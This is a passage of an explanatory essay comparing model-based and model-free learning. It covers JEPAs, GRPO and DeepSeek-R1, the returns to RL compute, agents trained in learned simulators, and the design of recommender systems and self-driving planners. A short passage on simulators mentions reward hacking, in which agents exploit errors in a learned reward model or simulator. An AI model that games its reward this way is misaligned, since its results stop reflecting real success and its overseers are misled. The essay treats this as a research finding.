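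The comparison between models trained on the same texts is fairly convincing. A smaller experiment also gave a next-token model pairs of captions for the same image, but its score rose only from 0.42 to 0.43, compared with 0.62 for the JEPA. The JEPA's advantage therefore came from how it used the pairs, not just from having them. However, the researchers tuned settings only for the good-view JEPA.

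The comparison with Qwen is much less fair. The small model was trained on descriptions of images and then tested on captions, while Qwen was trained on text of every kind. An image-captioning model had also written two of the three descriptions of each image, so the text model's training data contained information from a system that processed images. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with a paraphrase made from text alone, a JEPA's score fell from 1.07 to 0.60. The lead also depends on the training settings. A fourth run, with a different weight on one term of the loss, scored only 1.21, though the average of all four runs was still 1.68.

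Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in an idealised setting, JEPAs trained separately on images and text learn the same embedding, apart from a rotation. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique up to that rotation. Li (2026) points out in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that this assumption generally fails if the two views in each pair always show exactly the same state of the world. For example, if objects differ in colour and size, an encoder that records only colour and one that records only size can both reach zero loss, but no rotation turns one embedding into the other. Li accepts that the experiments are still evidence about which views work better.

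*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) tested whether an embedding that matches the scene more closely gives better predictions. In a small artificial task, the next token depended on both the scene and another detail that varied between views. A JEPA's embedding matched the scene more closely than a next-token model's did. But a simple classifier gave the correct token a typical probability of only 51% when it used the JEPA's embedding, against 68% when it used the next-token model's. When the token depended on the scene alone, the JEPA did slightly better. So agreement with an image model measures one useful property of an embedding, but a model can score well on it and still lose information that another task needs.

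The study has even less bearing on planning. Its JEPAs compare two embeddings directly, without a learned predictor, and Balestriero and LeCun state that their analysis doesn't cover world models that predict the effect of an action. They also treat the camera's viewpoint as a detail to discard because a caption doesn't reveal it, but they acknowledge that a world model acting through a camera has to track it.

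## Has reinforcement learning on language models strengthened the model-free side?

Next-token prediction gives a language model broad knowledge, but leading developers now appear to spend much more computing on teaching it to use that knowledge through trial and error. This second stage is usually model-free. It has extended model-free learning from video games to mathematics and programming, so the case for model-free learning is much stronger than when Vendrov wrote in 2022. But this training works only on a network that has already learned much by prediction, and it takes a lot of time and computing on tasks where each attempt is slow. For those tasks, some researchers are going back to learned models of the environment.

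### One question, eight answers

RL with verifiable rewards uses tasks that a program can check, such as a math problem with a known answer or a coding exercise with tests. The language model writes an answer, the program returns a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

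PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, judges each result against the estimate of a value function. For a language model, this usually means training a second network about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* adds that such a network is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO therefore drops the value function. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest:

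Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then maximises PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the group, minus a penalty:

(1/G) Σ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL

As before, ρᵢ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The penalty D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty's weight.

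Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The table shows how these values change with the number of correct answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
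|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when most of the other answers in its group are wrong. But if all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it will almost never produce one. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

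The method is also crude, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one bad one, training makes all ten less likely. Training can separate the good steps from the bad only by averaging over many answers.

GRPO counts as model-free because it trains a policy whose actions are tokens, and no separate part of the system predicts what the environment will do next or compares the consequences of several actions. GRPO also has no value function, which Gu would count as a world model.

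### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipping the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They rewarded the model, called R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1, which also went through rounds of imitation, reached 79.8%. It solved 75% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training.

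During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The model had learned to check its work and try other approaches, which Guo and colleagues describe as a form of search within the text. This is part of what a planner does, but R1-Zero learned to do it because it led to reward, and the system had no built-in search procedure or predictor.

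Guo and colleagues also tried an explicit planner. They split answers into parts and used tree search, the method behind MuZero, to explore possible continuations with the help of a value network. There were far more possible continuations than moves in chess, and limiting their number could leave the search stuck on poor solutions. The value network was also too hard to train, so the model couldn't keep improving through its own searches. The team cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. Still, this is one of the few published cases in which researchers tried both methods on a large language model, and the model-free method worked better.

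The result also depended heavily on what the model had learned before. In early experiments with smaller models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning reached 47.0%, but a copy trained only to imitate R1's answers reached 72.6%. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data for the large model behind R1 contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

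### Returns to more computing

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how results improve as this stage grows. On mathematics problems, the share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

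R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the amount of computing used, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, four times C_mid brings 80% of the gain and ten times brings 91%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

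The ceiling varied with the training method. For example, calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models also had higher ceilings, which again suggests that the success of reinforcement learning depends on the network it starts from. But the curve applies to one model trained on one set of questions, so it can't show where progress would stop if developers kept improving both.

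A ceiling may not be visible in most training runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only very late. A simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits the data about as well. Forecasts from either law were very reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable in coding and planning tasks. Such forecasts are useful for budgeting the next training run, but their range is too short to predict which architecture will dominate.

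Developers have increased this spending quickly. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, still described it as small next to pretraining. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) credited it with major gains in capability. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a later SemiAnalysis estimate of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing use. The share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

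These are shares of all computing, including what the companies use to serve customers. If the two categories cover all training, post-training now takes nearly 90% of it. But the figures come from outside the companies, and those for the latest quarters are projections. The amount of computing used for pretraining may not have shrunk. If total computing grew tenfold, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one.

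Reinforcement learning can use a large share of computing without producing a large share of the learning. It uses a lot of computing partly because trial and error is slow. Lambert cites a training run at Microsoft in which the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for mathematics and science. Other language models often have to grade work that no program can check, which adds to the computing.

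### New abilities or greater reliability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether this training teaches models anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when k was small, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

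A made-up example shows how training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Before training, the model solves problem X in 20% of attempts and problem Y in 2%. Afterwards, it solves X in 90% and never solves Y. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only X.

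Other researchers dispute the conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models still did better. The results are compatible if short training mostly improves existing skills and longer training sometimes builds new ones from them. This is also consistent with GRPO's formula, because a model can start learning from a problem it solves only occasionally.

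The distinction matters more for explaining where the skill came from than for economic importance. Suppose a job has 40 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job in 1.5% of attempts. One that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in 67%, even though it may have no new skill at any single step. If Yue and colleagues are right, most of the knowledge comes from self-supervised learning, but customers would still be paying for the reliability that model-free learning added.

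### How much can one attempt teach?

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related criticism in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, arguing that reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt. A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only from whether the answer was right.

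If the model succeeds with probability p, the result contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits when it is 25%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Marking each answer right or wrong provided at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. The original model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A model could hardly learn much mathematics from so little information, but it could learn which of its existing methods tend to work. This supports Yue and colleagues' view, at least for R1-Zero.

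But the number of bits in the training signal is a poor guide to how much a system learns, both here and in LeCun's comparison of training methods. AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from just the rules and the results of its own games, because it could work out a great deal by computing.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by working for longer, allowing the extra time is often cheaper than doing more reinforcement learning. But it thinks the data on scaling is limited and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. It also thinks reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do otherwise, however long they worked.

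### Who gets the credit for the mathematics of 2026?

In 2025, language models scored at the gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, they were solving research problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but developers have not published enough about how they trained these models to separate the contribution of each stage. Ord's essay describes little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also starts from the view that pretraining stalled, and attributes recent gains mainly to the extra computing that models use while answering.

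Newer figures undermine that starting point. OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict text before any reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes from it that pretraining is still bringing improvements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds with a similar curve for Anthropic's models and notes that laboratories rarely share such data. Pretraining and reinforcement learning have therefore been improving at the same time, and models have also been spending more time on each answer.

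The stages also overlap. Lambert describes a method from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models by reinforcement learning, then train a single model to imitate them. The final model might, for example, learn mathematics by imitating a specialist that learned it through trial and error.

### AlphaProof's exact checker

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Thomas Hubert and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach to olympiad mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts only valid steps. The state is the list of statements left to prove, and each action is a proof step. After each step, Lean calculates exactly what is left to prove. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the suggestions.

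At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard, though some problems took up to three days. A year later, language models reached gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language and finishing within the contestants' time limit.

AlphaProof plans in the full sense, so its success shows that search can work well in mathematics. But it offers little support for LeCun's architecture, because it relies on Lean's rules, which people wrote and which are never wrong. AlphaProof therefore didn't have to learn a world model, and its search couldn't exploit a model's errors. DeepSeek's tree search failed because ordinary written reasoning has no rules that define what a step is and whether it is valid. AlphaProof avoided this problem because Lean has such rules.

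### Practising in a simulated world

In most work, there is no exact checker and attempts are slow or risky. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that these problems now limit agents more than their learning algorithms do. An agent practising machine learning engineering may wait hours for a model to train before it gets a reward. An agent practising in someone's live account could move money or do other things that nobody can undo.

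Slow feedback also interferes with learning. While one attempt is running, updates from other attempts keep changing the policy, so the reward arrives for an outdated version. If each update made an action 5% more likely, the action would be about 11 times as likely after 50 updates. PPO and GRPO rely on this ratio staying close to 1, and their clipping would discard most of the learning signal from a late success.

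Yang proposes training agents mainly inside a learned world model and using the real world sparingly, to test the agents and correct the model. This is Sutton's Dyna on a much larger scale. The model would predict the effects, rewards and costs of actions, and would also generate realistic tasks.

A language model can serve as the simulator for agents that work with text. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues used one to reason about how an environment would respond to each action. In settings where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but resource-intensive, agents trained only on these simulated responses matched agents trained with PPO or GRPO in the real environment. Further training in the real environment improved them, with far fewer real interactions than usual. An agent trained this way is model-based, even if the update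 rule is GRPO, because a learned model generated its experience.

Other agents use predictions when choosing an action. WebDreamer, by Yu Gu and colleagues (2024), has a language model predict the result of each of several possible clicks on a website, then takes the most promising one. It did better than agents that acted directly. In a test environment, it was competitive with a tree search that actually tried the clicks, and was four to five times as efficient. That kind of search is also impossible when an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email. StarWM's predictions similarly improved a language model's play in StarCraft II.

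Results have been less encouraging where agents had to decide when to look ahead. Chu and colleagues envisage agents that react quickly to easy situations and simulate several steps when a task requires it. Cheng Qian and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) by giving agents a world model to consult. Some almost never used it, others misused its predictions, and performance sometimes fell when they had to use it. Agents therefore need to learn when to trust a world model, even if it predicts well.

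The simulators can also be unreliable. In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly predicted no more than about 60% of the non-trivial changes in a set of text games. At that rate, ten predictions in a row would all be right less than 1% of the time. Newer models are probably much better, but even a rare error can matter if training rewards the agent for exploiting it. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of this kind of reward hacking. A simulated environment makes the problem harder because it also replaces the world with learned predictions.

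### Sutton, Silver and learning from experience

The best-known defence of reinforcement learning against language models doesn't defend model-free learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that experience will overtake human data as the main source of AI's abilities, because high-quality human data is running out and imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. They argue that an agent's own experience has no such limit and gets more useful as the agent improves. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated around 100 million more.

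Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on real effects. A health assistant's rewards, for example, might be based on a user's heart rate and sleep. The shift in computing towards reinforcement learning fits their forecast, but today's training falls well short of it. R1-Zero started from a network trained on human text, learned by answering separate questions, and stopped learning when training ended.

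Like LeCun, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent should plan with a learned world model, which would predict how its actions will affect the world and what rewards will follow. They disagree with him mainly about how an agent should acquire its knowledge. LeCun wants most of it to come from observation, with as little reinforcement learning as possible, while they put action and reward at the centre. Both sides expect the most capable agents to plan with a learned model, though GRPO's successes in mathematics and coding have not yet required such planning.

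## Are recommender systems model-based?

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. Vendrov thought model-based architectures already dominated this market in 2022. Large recommenders do choose items by comparing learned predictions of how a person will respond. But they usually predict only the immediate response, not how the recommendation will change the person. Where companies have aimed for longer-term results, they have relied heavily on model-free reinforcement learning.

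### From thousands of posts to one feed

A large platform has too many items to examine each one closely for every visitor, so it narrows them down in stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, along with notes that outline these stages (X, 2026).

The system first gathers candidate posts, collecting recent ones from accounts the person follows and searching for promising ones from other accounts. For this search, one network turns the person's history into an embedding, another turns each post into an embedding, and the system takes the posts that match best. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide to the code that X released in August 2026, puts the total at a few thousand candidates.

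A larger network then predicts how likely the person is to respond to each candidate in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The August version makes about sixty predictions per post. The system multiplies each one by a weight that X has chosen and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ P(responseᵢ)

Suppose a simpler recommender predicts three responses to two posts, A and B.

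| Response | Weight | Probability for A | Adds to A's score | Probability for B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Report | −100 | 0.001 | −0.10 | 0.0005 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.10 | | 0.20 |

The recommender shows B first, even though the person is only half as likely to like it.

The last stage is re-ranking. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44, so that one author can't fill the feed. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and spreads out similar posts. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace any that fail later checks.

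*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X's weights in August included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A report had a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done, so people who believed that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. If a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

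### The case for calling this planning

The scoring stage fits the definition of planning. Showing a post is the action, the person's response is the consequence, and the weights define the objective. Looking one step ahead is enough, since V-JEPA 2-AC also planned only one action ahead when it controlled a robot arm.

The weights also resemble part of LeCun's design. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun suggested that the configurator might adjust the agent's costs only by setting the relative weights of a few hard-wired drives. In a recommender, people set the weights.

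A recommender that keeps the weights separate from the predictions can adopt a new objective at once, which is one of a planner's main advantages. If engineers changed the weights in the example to 2 for a reply and −10 for a report, A would score 0.11 and B 0.085, so A would come first from the next visit on. An ordinary Q-learner trained on the old weights would have to relearn its values.

Platforms often change these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes. In 2023, a reply on Twitter counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as 10 likes. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 that August to −55.72 in early December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM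 UPDATE*, a thread on X's releases by a user named Mick.

### The case against

A recommender like X's predicts a list of a person's responses to a post. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, it doesn't predict the next state of the world, which here would include what the person will be like after seeing the post, so it has nothing to feed back into the predictor to look further ahead.

In terms of the Bellman equation, the recommender estimates the immediate reward r but leaves out γV(s′), the value of the state that follows. Suppose B tends to start arguments that make people less likely to return, so that the posts on the person's next visit would earn 0.15 after B and 0.30 after A. With no discount, A's total would be 0.40 and B's 0.35, but the recommender would still show B first.

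A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero would make the same choice, because it too would score every candidate by its expected immediate reward and pick the highest. Scoring candidates isn't enough to make a system a planner, since otherwise all Q-learning would be planning. Unlike that Q-learner, the recommender predicts each response separately and applies the weights afterwards. This difference is real, but small compared with the ability to simulate a whole evening of scrolling.

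The weights can partly make up for the missing term. Engineers may give replies a high weight because they have found that users who reply come back more often. The weight then works as a rough value function that the engineers estimated themselves. But it is the same for every user, and it doesn't depend on whether the reply is part of a friendly conversation or a quarrel.

X's system also doesn't predict how one post will affect the response to another. The ranking network scores each candidate post without access to the others, which keeps the scores consistent and lets X store them. A world model might learn that people tire of an author after three posts in a row. X instead handles this with fixed penalties in the re-ranking stage, although it says in its notes that the system has no hand-engineered features and does without most heuristics. If someone refreshes the feed within three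 minutes, the system can reuse up to 750 stored scores regardless of what the person has done since, whereas a controller that replans after every step would use that new information.

The effects it leaves out can be large. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned people to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. As Nature Asia summarises the results, the algorithmic feed made people use X more, moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The accounts someone follows help determine their next feed, so recommendations were changing the state from which later recommendations start. X's formula does include the probability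 that a person will follow a post's author, but it gives every follow the same weight, regardless of how the follow changes later feeds.

### Reinforcement learning from records

Reinforcement learning is the obvious way to take later visits into account, and YouTube was using it by 2018. Minmin Chen and colleagues described the method in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Their policy chose among millions of videos and was one of several sources of candidates for YouTube's ranking stage. It learned from records of what people had watched, so training didn't require experimenting on viewers at every step.

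Such records reflect the choices of earlier recommenders. If the old system showed one video nine times as often as another that people enjoyed just as much, the records contain nine times as many successes for the first. Simple training would copy that preference. Chen and colleagues corrected for it by multiplying each training example by

[ π(a) / β(a) ] · K (1 − π(a))ᴷ⁻¹

Here π(a) is the new policy's probability of recommending video a, β(a) is the estimated probability that the old system would have recommended it, and K is the number of videos shown together. Dividing by β gives more weight to videos that the old system rarely showed. The remaining factor accounts for the fact that a good video only needs to be somewhere in the set. When K is 16, this factor is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1% but only 0.08 for one with 30%, so once a video is likely to appear, training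 shifts to raising the probability of others. In a live test, adding this factor raised viewing time by 0.85%.

This kind of correction is easier for a platform than for a self-driving car learning from human drivers, because a platform can record the information its own system used. The drivers in the earlier example braked for obstacles that were missing from the data.

SlateQ, which Google researchers also tested on YouTube, deals with sets of recommendations, or slates. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 videos from 500, far too many to learn a value for each. Eugene Ie and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person picks at most one video from a slate and that only this choice affects what happens next. The value of the slate is then

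Q(s, slate) = Σ P(i | s, slate) Q(s, i)

where P is the probability that the person picks video i and Q(s, i) is the long-term value if they do. A sensational video that people pick 30% of the time, with a long-term value of 2, adds 0.6 to the slate's value. A documentary that they pick 20% of the time, with a value of 4, adds 0.8. In a live test, SlateQ brought more engagement than the existing system, which considered only immediate responses. It is a hybrid, because P is a learned prediction of what the person will do, but the long-term values come from model-free learning.

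Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, later applied reinforcement learning to retention, meaning whether people come back. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), Qingpeng Cai and colleagues trained a policy to shorten the time between visits. At each request, the policy chooses the weights for combining that person's predicted responses, whereas X's engineers set such weights by hand. Kuaishou launched the method across its app after live tests showed better retention. This is probably the best deployed answer to the objection that recommenders ignore the future, but it is model-free, because the policy learns which weights tend to bring people back without predicting how those people will change.

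### Predicting users as language models predict text

Meanwhile, the predictors themselves have become much more like language models. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe a recommender at Meta with 1.5 trillion parameters. It treats a person's history as one long sequence that alternates between the items shown, x, and the person's responses, u, and it predicts the response to each new candidate:

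P(uₙ₊₁ | x₁, u₁, …, xₙ, uₙ, xₙ₊₁)

In a live test against a system that hundreds of people had refined over several years, the new ranking model raised the main engagement metric by 12.4% and the main consumption metric by 4.4%. By comparison, Zhai and colleagues consider gains of about 0.5% significant on a service with billions of users.

The model also kept improving with scale, whereas the older type levelled off at about 200 billion parameters. On the retrieval task, the fitted curve implies that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 4.5 percentage points to how often the right item is among the model's top 100. The model learned mainly from users' behavior. A version given only the items' content had the right item in its top 100 in 11.6% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the full model.

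This is the best candidate for a world model among deployed recommenders. From the platform's point of view, x is its own action and u is the world's response, so the formula fits the narrow definition for a single step. Since the platform chooses every x, engineers could also simulate a whole session by repeatedly sampling a response, adding it to the sequence and trying another item. When Meta's system ranks posts, it scores each candidate once instead of running such simulations, and the gains came from better prediction rather than from looking further ahead.

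X's ranking network, which it adapted from its Grok-1 language model, likewise predicts responses from a person's history. Kuaishou's OneRec generates the recommendation itself. It represents each video as a short series of tokens and writes out the tokens of the videos to show next, much as a language model writes a sentence (Guorui Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *OneRec Technical Report*). This replaces most of the separate stages.

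OneRec first learns to predict videos that people responded well to. It is then trained by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO that uses groups of generated videos instead of groups of answers. People never see most of these videos, so a second network, trained on past responses, estimates how much they would have liked each one. OneRec is therefore trained using a learned model of its users, though only for one step at a time.

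Generating video recommendations this way roughly matched Kuaishou's whole existing pipeline in live tests. When the system then generated several options and showed those with the best predicted response, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. So even a system designed to output recommendations directly did better when it compared predicted consequences before acting.

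*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes relying only on learned rewards as a limitation and adds rewards based on people's actual responses. Together with a more efficient network, the new rewards increased time spent in the two apps by a further 0.47% and 0.74%. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) shows that researchers are still working on how best to train such systems.

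### How realistic are simulated users?

To plan over many visits, a recommender would need a model of how people behave and change over time. Researchers wrote the rules for the earliest simulators themselves. RecSim, which Ie and colleagues released in 2019, includes an environment in which "chocolate" items are enjoyable at once but reduce a simulated person's satisfaction, while "kale" items do the opposite. A recommender can learn there to accept less engagement now for more later, but how well that strategy would work with real people depends on how accurate the simulator's assumptions are.

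At Alibaba, Jing-Cheng Shi and colleagues (2018) built Virtual Taobao, a simulator learned from the records of hundreds of millions of customers of the shopping site Taobao. One network generated realistic customers, and another imitated how customers responded to search results. The researchers trained a search policy entirely inside the simulator, and in live tests it did better than policies trained by ordinary supervised learning. This is model-based reinforcement learning in the full sense. But the researchers had to reduce the reward for actions outside the usual range, because the policy would otherwise overfit to the simulator. The simulated customers also matched real ones mainly in statistics such as purchase rates for different groups, which is less demanding than predicting how one customer's tastes will develop.

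Language models can simulate individual users. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (An Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,000 simulated users based on real people's film ratings. The simulated users distinguished films their real counterparts had watched from other films with about 65% accuracy. They also tended to accept a similar number of films even when few of those offered suited them, which would make a poor recommender look better than it is. Se-eun Yoon and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and real users in conversations about films and found several differences. For example, the simulated users mentioned a narrower range of titles. Newer language models would probably do better on both tests.

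A simulator's predictions of long-term change are harder to check. A platform sees within seconds whether someone liked a video, but it may take months to learn whether a feed has changed what the person enjoys, and the platform can't test a different feed on the same person over the same months. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict how recommendations would shift people's preferences. It worked well, but they tested it on simulated people, whose preferences they could look up.

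### Three answers to Vendrov's claim

If "model-based" means that a system learned by predicting, Vendrov was right to call recommenders model-based, and the large sequence models built since 2022 have strengthened the claim.

If "model-based" means consulting a predictor before acting, recommender systems are model-based for one step but mostly not beyond that. Platforms compare predicted responses to thousands of items at every visit, and OneRec's results suggest that this comparison is still worth making. But the deployed systems that optimize for later visits mostly learn values or policies from experience, as in Kuaishou's work on retention. Virtual Taobao is an exception because it uses a learned model in training, though its policy doesn't look ahead when it acts.

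The claim that recommender systems are model-based is weakest as a statement about architecture. The usual pipeline has separate parts, including a predictor and an adjustable objective, but none of them predicts the person's next state, as the central module in LeCun's design would. OneRec also merges several of these parts into one network. The income from recommendations is therefore good evidence that learned prediction is profitable, but little evidence that planning several steps ahead would or wouldn't be.

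## Are self-driving cars model-based?

A self-driving car must look beyond the next instant to avoid collisions, whereas a recommender can make money by predicting one response at a time. Traditional self-driving systems forecast several seconds of traffic and compare possible paths before they move, so Vendrov had good reason to call them model-based in 2022. Since then, several developers have switched to networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and Tesla runs some cars with nobody inside on such a network. Learned world models have also become common in the simulators where these companies train and test their software.

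### Predict, compare, drive, repeat

The traditional design has separate modules. A perception module turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. A planner generates candidate paths for the car, and a cost function scores them for danger, discomfort, delay and broken traffic rules. The car starts along the path with the lowest expected cost, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new readings.

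The expected cost of a path is

cost(path) = Σ P(b) C(path, b)

where b is one possible behaviour of the other road users, P(b) is its probability, and C is the cost of driving that path if b happens.

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car whose indicator is on. The oncoming car may turn off before the junction or carry straight on. The penalty is 100 for a near-collision and 1 for each second of delay.

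| Candidate path | Cost if the other car turns off | Cost if it carries straight on | Expected cost if turning off is 70% likely | Expected cost if turning off is 98% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 0 | 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Wait | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 4.04 |

The self-driving car waits when the probability that the other car will turn off is 70%. Half a second later the other car slows down, which raises the probability to 98%. The planner's threshold for turning is about 96%, so it now chooses to turn. Nobody had to write a rule for this junction, because the planner decides from the forecast and the penalties for each outcome.

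This design is a form of planning, like model predictive control, whether its parts are hand-written or learned. Engineers usually wrote the cost function and the equations for the car's own motion, while the prediction module was more often a trained network. The design's success therefore supports planning in general more than it supports LeCun's proposal.

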